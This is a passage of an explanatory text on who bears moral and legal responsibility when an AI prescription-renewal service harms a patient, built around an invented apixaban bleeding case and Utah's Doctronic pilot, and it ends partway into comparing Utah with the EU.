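Suppose that, in the invented apixaban case, a hospital does connect the woman's bleed with the AI's renewal, and she asks who is to blame. The physician named on the prescription never saw her request. The developer never met her, and few philosophers think it would be fitting to blame the software. A court may order someone to pay and a licensing board may discipline someone, but neither decision settles who is morally responsible. For example, a person can owe compensation for a harm they could not have prevented.

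### Control and knowledge

Many philosophers think a person is morally responsible for an action only if she meets two conditions. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, set them out as follows:

- **The control condition:** she had control over the decision or action. A loss of control excuses her only if it did not come from her own recklessness.
- **The epistemic condition:** she understood well enough what she was doing and what was likely to follow. Ignorance excuses her only if it did not come from her own negligence.

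Both conditions go back to Aristotle, and their exceptions are important in medicine. A surgeon who operates drunk has poor control of her hands, but she is to blame for being drunk. A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies may not know that the patient is allergic, but he should have asked. To judge someone fairly, we therefore have to consider what she could have found out with reasonable effort, as well as what she controlled and knew.

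### An AI that recommends doses for sepsis

Habli and colleagues apply the conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system that researchers at Imperial College London developed for patients with sepsis. Every four hours, it reads 48 features of a patient's electronic record and recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from the outcomes of thousands of past patients. A physician decides whether to follow its advice, so she seems to meet both conditions. Habli and colleagues argue that the system weakens both, because it takes over interpreting the data.

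The physician has less control because nobody can specify in advance everything she would want the system to consider. Electronic records cannot capture all the fluid a patient loses, so the system might recommend more fluid when the physician can see that the patient already has too much. It might act on a strange blood result that she would dismiss as a laboratory error. It also ignores the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend a sudden dose change that physicians would usually avoid.

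She knows less because the system has data on only part of the patient's situation, and even its designers often cannot tell why it recommended a dose. Doctors also disagree about how best to treat sepsis, so she has no settled standard to check the advice against.

This puts the physician in a dilemma, because the AI adds little if she works out her own answer, but she has even less control and knowledge if she accepts its advice blindly. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions, and that assessments of responsibility should include developers and safety engineers. In the University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020), Habli adds that people must decide how large a gap in responsibility is acceptable and then work to reduce it.

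The dilemma seems overstated. A physician can rule out a dangerous dose without working out the best one. In a mock ward experiment by Festor and colleagues, intensive care physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations. Physicians have also long relied on laboratory tests whose workings they could not explain. If a laboratory with a good record reports a wrong result and the physician has no reason to doubt it, few people would blame her for acting on it. Much of her responsibility lies in deciding when to rely on the laboratory, and the same could be true when she uses an AI.

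### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave the problem its name in 2004. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
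3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
5. Society is not going to give up such machines.
6. There will therefore be harms for which it is unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using the candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

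Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in places without an experienced pathologist. The designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but more likely to raise a false alarm. A false alarm can cost a patient money and cause distress, but Matthias thinks the programmer did his best and is not to blame. He rejects the objection that an expert should check every diagnosis, because nobody would need the machine if experts were available. The same could be said of a renewal service meant to spare patients a visit to the doctor.

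The third premise does not fit all clinical software, since a developer can freeze a system's rules before releasing it. This may not matter much, because a frozen language model can still surprise its makers. The step to the fourth premise is more doubtful. A company may be unable to predict which patients will get a false alarm, but still know roughly how many will and have chosen to accept that number. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without properly advertising its dangers. This makes the gap much smaller, because a patient may have good grounds to complain about the decision to sell or use a system even if nobody could have predicted its particular mistake.

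Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. If so, some apparent gaps may exist because powerful companies avoid responsibility they could fairly bear.

### When the physician takes the blame

The simplest way to avoid a gap in responsibility is to keep the clinician responsible. The patient then knows whom to ask, and a physician who expects to take the blame has a reason to check. Physicians in charge of a patient already collect advice from colleagues and are supposed to notice when it is bad. But blaming a physician for missing an error is fair only if she had a reasonable chance of noticing it.

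Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which she had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person similarly protects the system's reputation at her expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

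The managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Newspapers still mainly blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell mostly on them when designers, managers and regulators had shaped what they could see and do.

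The physician named on an AI renewal could easily end up in the same position. Utah's contract with Doctronic, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, provides for physicians who take part in a renewal "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deal with the patient. The contract protects them from some kinds of professional discipline, but a patient who sees a physician's name on the bottle may still assume the physician made the decision. When physicians were still approving every renewal, Matt Pavelle of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work". If so, it would be odd for the physician to take all the blame.

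Calling a physician a crumple zone can also excuse too much. If she has the time, information and power to stop a bad renewal but signs it without reading it, she deserves blame. She is a crumple zone only to the extent that she is blamed more than her control and knowledge justify.

### Sharing responsibility by what people could foresee

Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* that clinicians and software companies should share responsibility. They distinguish a duty to look after someone, which applies before anything goes wrong, from accountability for harm afterwards. Clinicians have a duty of care to their patients. They believe a company that sells software meant to influence treatment should accept a similar duty because it has chosen to affect those patients.

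A company that fails in this duty is accountable for a resulting harm if it acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Smith and colleagues think a company often acts more freely than a physician. Nobody forces the company to sell the software, but the physician may work in a hospital that has paid for it, an insurer may expect her to use it, and a patient may have asked for it.

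Smith and colleagues illustrate foreseeability with a model that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia. In the data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. The model therefore predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. No hospital used the model, but if one had, it might have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment they needed. Smith and colleagues think the physician and the company could then share responsibility, because the physician should have known that asthma is dangerous and the company could have foreseen that a busy physician might miss the mistake.

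For the same reason, Smith and colleagues don't think a company can pass all responsibility to clinicians by warning them that its software makes errors. The company knows that clinicians are imperfect, and it sells the software as able to detect things they cannot, so it can hardly expect them to catch every error. It may be unable to predict a particular error, but it can predict that there will be some. Smith and colleagues call such errors "foreseeably unforeseeable", and their point is a good reply to Matthias.

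Foreseeability is hard to apply as a test, however, because it depends on how one describes the harm. Anyone could foresee that software might make a mistake, but almost nobody could foresee that it would renew too strong a dose for this woman. The fairest description is probably one specific enough for someone to have acted on, such as "the system will miss declining kidney function in people who take apixaban". People also tend to overestimate how foreseeable a harm was once it has happened. When several people could have foreseen a harm, foreseeability alone does not determine how much responsibility each should bear.

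Whichever answer one prefers, it is useful to distinguish duties before an event from blame after it. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI* (Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, builds a model that includes both kinds of responsibility for clinicians, institutions and regulators. A developer who leaves out a necessary kidney check has failed in a duty on the day the service opens, even if no patient ever bleeds. In the apixaban case, nobody can be certain that a kidney test would have prevented the bleed. That uncertainty makes it harder to blame anyone for the injury, but it does not make leaving out the test any less wrong.

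### Responsibility spread across an organisation

When many people contribute to a decision, each may think someone else is responsible for it. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss a "digital tumour board", software that scores possible treatments for breast cancer. A tumour board is normally a group of specialists who discuss each patient. If the software contributes a bad recommendation, those who might be responsible include its developers, the company that sells it, the hospital, the head of the department and the attending physician.

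Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility. The term comes from social psychology, where the best-known example is the bystander effect, in which witnesses to an emergency fail to help because nobody feels responsible enough to act. Bleher and Braun think a responsibility gap results when an organisation manages diffusion badly, so it is avoidable. Hospitals already divide responsibility among many people. In Germany, for example, the head physician is legally responsible for a department, and the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment.

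This explains how a gap can arise among well-meaning people, but not who should answer for a particular harm. A patient who learns that responsibility for her injury is spread across many people still has nobody to ask. Someone should therefore divide the duties in advance and make sure that none is missing. If nobody has done so, the managers who set up the service are the most obvious people to blame.

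### Taking responsibility in advance

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Bleher and Braun summarise his view, people often assign responsibility in complicated situations. For example, they hold a pet's owner responsible for the damage it does, even if she had no direct control over the pet and could not have foreseen the harm.

Whether this closes the gap depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias mentions two meanings. A responsible person may be one who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or one whom it is fitting to resent or praise. The first is close to answerability, the duty and ability to explain and justify a decision to the person it affected.

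Suppose a woman keeps a gentle dog behind a sound fence. A storm knocks the fence down in the night, and the dog bites a neighbour. She owes him an explanation and an apology, and perhaps his medical costs, but he would be wrong to call her careless. By getting a dog, she agreed to answer for what it does, but whether she is to blame depends on how she behaved.

A clinic can similarly agree in advance to answer for an AI's decisions, so that a patient always has someone to ask about them. Tigard's approach therefore works well for answerability, but it works less well for blame because some harms may still be nobody's fault.

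The person who accepts responsibility also needs some power over the system. If a clinic paid a physician to "take responsibility" for 10,000 renewals that she never saw, she would only be there to take the blame for errors she had no chance to prevent. Responsibility must also be accepted towards patients. Utah's contract makes Doctronic "fully responsible for the proper and efficient monitoring, operation and maintenance" of its activities in the pilot. But Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Whatever the legal effect, a company that accepts responsibility towards the state but denies it to patients has not fully accepted it.

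### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for that gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) formalizes this idea mathematically. In its basic sense, a person is responsible for a bad outcome if she could have prevented it no matter what the people acting after her did. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference submission that goes unreviewed. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that gap, which they call second-order responsibility.

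In a clinical version, a developer decides whether a screen will show kidney results, and then a physician decides whether to stop a renewal. Suppose she can stop a dangerous renewal only if the screen shows the result. The developer leaves the result out, and the renewal goes through. The physician could not have prevented this. The developer could not have guaranteed a safe outcome by showing the result either, because the physician might have ignored it. Neither is therefore responsible in the basic sense. But the developer is second-order responsible, because showing the result would have made the physician responsible for any dangerous renewal she let through.

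With more people, there can be a gap at the second order too, and someone may be responsible for that gap at the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* people each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier ones did, then someone is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*, provided that some combination of choices could have prevented the harm.

Their main technical result is about how hard it is to check whether responsibility up to a given order is enough to close every gap. The check involves statements of the form "for every choice one person makes, another has a choice such that...", and each further order adds two more layers of such statements. No known method does this quickly for every arrangement. A small clinic could list the possibilities by hand, but the result suggests that a large organisation could not easily prove that its procedures leave no gaps.

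The model leaves out much that matters for blame, including that people in a clinic act many times and often do not know what others have done. It also counts every option, whatever its drawbacks. A regulator could have prevented all harm from AI renewals by banning them, so in the basic sense it is responsible for every bad renewal it allows. But it may have had good reasons to allow the service, such as preventing harm to patients who would otherwise run out of medicine. The formal result can identify people who could have closed a gap, but whether they should have done so is a separate moral judgement.

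### What each party in the apixaban case controlled and knew

To apply these answers to the apixaban case, assume a developer wrote the software and a clinic uses it to run the online service. The clinic employs the physician whose name is on the prescription, and a state regulator approved the arrangement. In Utah, Doctronic acts as both developer and clinic.

| | Controlled | Knew | Could have found out |
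|---|---|---|---|
| Named prescriber | Whether to lend her name to the service, and whether to open the file | That kidney function matters for apixaban | That the form did not ask for a kidney test |
| Developer | The questions, the sources of data and the rules for escalation | That the system had no kidney results | Why they matter for this drug |
| Clinic | Which drugs to offer, who reviews renewals and how fast | That no physician would see the request first | How many of its apixaban patients lacked a recent test |
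| Regulator | Whether the service could open, for which drugs and on what conditions | That apixaban was on the approved list | That the system had no kidney results |

The **prescriber** had no real control over this renewal because she didn't know about it. If she was at fault, it was for earlier letting the service use her name without reading the form. Reading it would have taken a few minutes, and a physician should notice that a form for apixaban does not mention kidneys. She would have a good excuse if the clinic had told her that the system checked kidney function. Some services also tell patients not to expect the prescriber's involvement. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* states that a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". A company that tells patients this cannot later claim it was relying on the physician to catch its errors.

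The **developer** had the most direct control. Doctronic's *Prescription refills* says that its system consults a national record of prescriptions and a database of drug interactions, allergies and contraindications. The invented developer made similar choices and could have added a rule to escalate any apixaban request without a recent kidney test. It could hardly claim not to have known about the need for monitoring, which is well known. Doctronic's *Get Apixaban Treatment Online*, which advertises visits with the company's physicians, tells patients that the drug works with "the right dose and ongoing monitoring".

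The **clinic** could have involved the patient's usual doctor, who was the person most likely to have a kidney test or to order one. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic leaves it to the patient to tell the original prescriber about a renewal, although it adds the renewal to the patient's national prescription record. If the invented clinic did the same, it missed an easy chance to catch the problem.

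How much blame the **regulator** deserves depends on when the renewal took place. Utah's approved list included apixaban from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot is a doctor. But according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list before the launch, and the office removed the drugs they advised against. In January 2026, the office could reasonably have said that it had relied on expert advice.

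That excuse would have been much weaker by the summer. The Utah Medical Licensing Board had warned that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and the state itself had proposed in a May memorandum to require laboratory results for apixaban. In June, the American College of Physicians also pointed out that renewal decisions may require laboratory monitoring. If Utah then let the AI renew apixaban without a kidney test or a physician's approval, it would knowingly accept the risk.

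### Where the answers agree

Most of the answers put the main responsibility on the people who designed and organised the service. Under the foreseeability test, the developer and the clinic both bear a large share, since both could have foreseen that some patients' kidneys would get worse unnoticed. The prescriber bears a smaller share if she could easily have read the form. If responsibility was diffuse, the clinic is mainly at fault, because it should have made kidney checks somebody's job. If nobody who handled the renewal could have prevented the harm, Jiang and Naumov's approach places responsibility on whoever set up the process that way.

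Even Matthias's argument does not excuse the developer, because the designers left kidney function out of the software, rather than the software learning to ignore it. The prescriber bears the main blame only on the view that the clinician always remains responsible, even though she neither made nor saw the decision. On Tigard's approach, the clinic owes the woman an explanation whoever is to blame, because it chose to delegate the decision.

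The answers work less well if everyone had a reasonable excuse. Perhaps the person who wrote the form assumed that a physician would check the kidneys, the physician assumed that the software did, and the clinic had assurances from both. The service as a whole clearly failed the woman, but it might be unfair to blame any of these people much. Smith and colleagues suggest treating a company as a group that can itself be responsible. She could then direct her complaint at the company, though it is less clear that a company can deserve resentment as a person can.

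Responsibility is harder to assign if everyone did their job well. Suppose the system required a kidney result, the developer had tested it on thousands of records, and the clinic audited it every month, but it misread one woman's result in a way nobody had reason to expect and renewed a dose that was too strong. This is the closest the case comes to a true responsibility gap. Unlike an unforeseeable drug reaction, for which patients do not usually blame anyone, this harm came from a wrong decision. A physician who misread the result could have explained to the woman how it happened and apologised for her own mistake. The clinic can apologise for relying on the system, but nobody can apologise for the misreading as their own.

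Even when nobody is to blame, the woman need not be left with nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, and only one is the lack of a person who deserves blame. The other three concern whether people can explain their part in a decision to those it affected, whether institutions can account for it to the public, and whether the people involved recognise their duty to prevent harm. A clinic can do something about all three.

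### If the reviewer has 20 seconds per case

Now suppose the physician does review each renewal before it goes out, but has only 20 seconds for each, or 180 an hour. She has no time to form her own view and must mostly trust the software, so the dilemma that Habli and colleagues describe is much more acute for her than for a physician treating sepsis.

She can still catch some errors in 20 seconds, such as a wrong name or a ticked box saying the patient is pregnant. It would be fair to blame her for missing those, at least if she was not exhausted, but not for missing a detail on the third page of a transcript. Her signature on a case like that shows that she had the power to stop the renewal, but not that she knew enough to do so.

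Much of the responsibility then moves to whoever set the pace. If the clinic requires 180 cases an hour, it can foresee that the physician will miss things, and it cannot honestly tell patients that she has carefully reviewed their renewals. If she chose the pace herself because the clinic pays her per case, and she could have taken longer, her ignorance is negligent and does not excuse her.

She may also be responsible for what she learns across many cases. If 2% of the renewals are for blood thinners, she sees more than 100 of these in a 40-hour week. She may not have time to investigate any of them, but she has many chances to notice that the screen never shows a kidney result. Once she notices, she has a duty to tell the clinic, and she should refuse to approve apixaban without a kidney test until the clinic fixes the screen. If the clinic then sends those renewals out without her approval,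 it bears most of the responsibility for the next bleed.

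## Who answers in law?

The woman in the invented apixaban case would have to win a legal claim to get compensation for her bleed, and showing that someone was morally to blame would not be enough. She could sue the physician or the clinic for negligence, or the software maker for supplying a defective product. She could also complain to the physician's licensing board or the medical device regulator. These bodies can punish someone or stop a product, but they do not normally pay patients.

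*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person in the United States, so she cannot sue the software and it cannot pay damages. She has to connect what it did to a person or a company.

### Negligence by a physician or clinic

According to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a patient who sues a physician in the United States or Germany must generally prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, that the physician breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. AI can complicate each of these elements.

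A physician clearly has a duty to someone she treats, but one who only lends her name to a renewal service may argue that the woman was never her patient.

To prove a breach, the patient must show that a reasonably careful physician would have acted differently. American juries usually decide this after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely mainly on court-appointed experts. Few physicians have supervised prescribing software, so the experts have little established practice to compare the physician's conduct with. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that most legal experts hold the physician responsible when she confirms or rejects an AI's suggestion. It adds that physicians may one day be negligent for ignoring a tool that has become standard.

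Causation may be the hardest part of the apixaban case, because the drug can cause bleeding even at the right dose. American courts normally require the patient to show that the breach more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients like her, four would have a serious bleed on the right dose and six on the old dose. Four of those six would have bled anyway, so the chance that the old dose caused her bleed is about one in three. If the old dose multiplies the risk by *R*, this chance is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. Evidence specific to her, such as a high drug level in her blood when she bled, could change this estimate.

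She would face the same difficulty if a careless physician had renewed the dose. With AI, she also needs the company's logs to find out what the system did with her answers.

A clinic can be liable for its employees' negligence at work and for its own negligence, such as choosing unsuitable software or failing to monitor it. The first kind of liability requires a negligent employee, and software is not an employee, so it may not apply if the AI made the mistake and all the staff acted reasonably. The second kind fits the apixaban case better, but the woman would need internal records to show what the clinic knew.

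### How mock jurors judge a physician who disagrees with an AI

Few lawsuits about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. They read about one radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI that had examined the same scans.

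2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI examined the scan | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
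| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist significantly more harshly when the AI had found the problem she missed than when it had missed it too. When both had missed it, participants did not judge her significantly less harshly than if she had used no AI, unless they also learned the AI's error rate.

The order of work also affects whether people fault the radiologist. In a second experiment, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand. Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save.

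Tacconelli and colleagues tested a treatment decision instead. A fictional cancer patient suffered harm after her physician either followed or rejected an AI's recommendation of a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults, arranged by the dose the patient received:

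| Dose the patient received | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. The differences are modest, but they suggest that agreeing with the AI counted at least as much as following normal practice.

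The 248 German physicians in the study also rated rejecting standard advice from the AI as less reasonable than accepting it (5.31 versus 6.03 on average). German courts draw their experts from this profession, so the pattern extends beyond juries. The responses date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

These results give physicians a reason to defer to the AI. If it flags a scan and the radiologist thinks it is a false alarm, she can order more tests at little risk to herself, although the patient will worry and someone must pay for the tests. If she overrules the AI and is wrong, its correct answer becomes evidence against her. One physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice might affect liability.

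A physician who defers to the AI when reviewing renewals will usually sign them. If she refuses a renewal that the AI recommended and the patient has a stroke, a lawyer can point out that the AI was right. Fear of this could lower the share of the AI's errors that she catches. She would still be unwise to rely on agreement with the AI as a defence, because the radiologists who made the same mistake as the AI gained little from having agreed with it. None of these experiments involved renewals, and participants read short summaries instead of sitting through a trial.

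Increasing physicians' liability would not necessarily solve the problem. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) uses a theoretical economic model and finds that physicians may use AI too little when their liability is intermediate and too much when it is high. In the model, high liability gives the AI company a stronger reason to make its product accurate, and physicians then rely on it too heavily.

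### Blame that moves to the patient

Jurors may also blame the AI, which raises the question of who would pay its share of the damages. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 Americans two invented cases each from a set of four, one of which involved a weight-loss plan and none of which involved prescribing. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself.

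About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault. Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user, who are the same person, the patient, in an online renewal service. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

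The cost to her depends on local rules. Suppose she loses $100,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the company, 30% on the physician and 10% on her:

- If each defendant pays only its own share, she can recover $90,000. If the company is bankrupt, she gets $30,000 from the physician.
- If each defendant is liable for the whole award, she can collect all $90,000 from the physician.
- If any fault of her own bars her claim, she gets nothing.

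Utah generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose an exception for generative AI, under which anyone who deploys or uses it without reasonable care could owe the full award. This would protect patients if the developer went bankrupt, but a physician with a small share of the fault might have to pay everyone else's share.

### When the software is the defective product

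Product liability concerns the product more than how someone used it. In many American states, a patient who claims that a design was defective must show that a reasonable, safer design was available. This is difficult when the fault lies somewhere inside a large language model. It is much easier in the apixaban case, because the developer could have added a rule requiring a recent kidney test.

A patient can also claim that the maker failed to warn her. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of drugs and devices can defend themselves by showing that they adequately warned the prescribing clinician. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think the doctrine may also protect an AI developer whose software advises a clinician. When software advises a patient directly, the defence has no basis because there is no clinician to warn.

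If courts applied this reasoning to renewals, a developer's legal risk would rise when physicians stopped approving each one. Even while physicians still approved them, the doctrine would not cover a complaint about the design, such as the missing kidney check. Etkin and Joralemon leave Utah's renewals aside because those renewals raise separate questions about licensing and companies practising medicine.

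American courts have not resolved whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a defective-design claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal, so other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

### What Utah waived and what it kept

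Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic allows the AI to authorise renewals. If the company keeps to the contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to act against it for doing so without a licence.

The division also agrees not to discipline a physician who only lends her name, if she has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. A physician who called the woman to ask about her kidneys would therefore seem to lose this protection, while one who never opened the file would keep it. The division presumably wanted to avoid disciplining people for decisions they had not made, but the condition gives physicians a reason to stay uninvolved. Physicians who review renewals do more than lend their names, so the waiver may not cover them either.

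A patient who complains to a licensing board ordinarily has to prove only that the physician broke professional rules, not that the physician injured her. If the prescriber in the apixaban case falls under the waiver, such a complaint would probably fail in Utah, and the AI has no licence for the board to revoke.

The waiver does not affect lawsuits. Under the contract, anyone harmed by the AI keeps their existing legal remedies, and a patient may seek "any legally available remedy" from Doctronic. The company must also hold the two state agencies harmless, which means it would bear the cost if someone sued them over the pilot.

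These clauses preserve the patient's rights without adding any. If Doctronic's terms of service validly limited its liability, the contract with the state would not remove that limit. American courts have often refused to enforce such terms in medical care, and the disclaimers in *Garcia* did not defeat the claim, but a patient cannot be sure of the result. The contract requires Doctronic to have sufficient financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance.

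Patients could also have trouble getting evidence. The contract exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point for review, but it does not say that patients may see the logs. Privacy law still applies, and a court could order Doctronic to produce the logs, though usually only after the patient has sued. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, warns that patients may struggle to obtain records that show what happened.

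In a March 2026 paper summarised by Stanford Law School and the university's AI institute, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says that the shortage of clinicians is real and that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis". She was concerned about accountability and the lack of any plan at that time for independent evaluation. Normally the physician who signs a prescription is responsible for problems with it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said that courts had not worked out whether the company takes on the same responsibility, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

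Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. The insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a lawsuit will be paid, but it does not determine whether the company is liable.

### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can waive only its own rules. In *Utah's prescription-renewal pilot program* (2026), which the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has summarised, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen raise two questions about whether the pilot complies with federal law.

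The first question is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would typically have to authorise it before anyone used it, even in a pilot, and the FDA does not appear to have reviewed it. Federal law exempts some software that supports a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. Etkin and Joralemon note that the FDA's revised January 2026 guidance on decision support assumes that clinicians supervise the software. A service in which no clinician reviews the renewal would be hard to fit within that exemption.

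The second question is whether an AI may authorise a refill. The federal statute requires a "practitioner licensed by law", which Gerke takes to mean a licensed human, so she says the pilot might break federal law, although the FDA had taken no enforcement action when she spoke. Her argument is strongest for renewals that no physician approves, because as long as a physician approves each one, Doctronic can reply that a licensed practitioner authorised it.

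A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would, as introduced, let AI count as a practitioner if a state statute authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has authorised it. The bill was still a proposal when Gerke and her colleagues wrote about it, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress has not passed it. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that other states are working on their own licensing systems for AI.

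Device law gives an injured patient little direct help. She generally cannot sue a company just for violating it, although in many states she could use the violation as evidence of negligence. FDA review can make her claim harder, because premarket approval, the most demanding kind of review, blocks many lawsuits over a device's design. A company cannot use this defence if its software has never been through premarket approval.

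Digital Diagnostics sells software that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The company has said that it accepts liability for the diagnoses made by the software, which the FDA authorised in 2018, when clinics use it as directed. A maker of renewal software could make the same promise, but its risks would be harder to predict because the software would cover almost 200 drugs instead of one test.

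### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes such claims easier. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a business that built and ran a renewal service could not avoid liability by saying it sold only a service.

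The patient must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions help her:

- **Evidence:** Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
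- **Causation:** If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.
- **Other people's mistakes:** The company owes her no less because a third party, such as a physician, also contributed to the harm.
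- **Contracts:** Terms of service cannot limit or exclude the company's liability to her.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, and many were far from ready in the autumn. According to Drug & Device Law Blog (2026), Lithuania and Croatia had adopted laws by September. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven more had taken only early steps. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition* lists five others, including Spain and Greece, with no known public progress. Hungary, the remaining country, apparently adopted its law around the new year.

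A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. National laws will also differ somewhat. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds differences in the defence for undiscoverable defects, compensation for non-material harm, and disclosure.

The directive does little for a patient who says a clinic used sound software carelessly. She would need to prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules.

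### The apixaban case in Utah and in Europe

Suppose one company built the renewal system and runs the service, as Doctronic does. For Utah, assume the renewal took place while the state's waiver was in force. For Europe, assume the service opened in 2027, in a country that allows such services and has adopted the directive.

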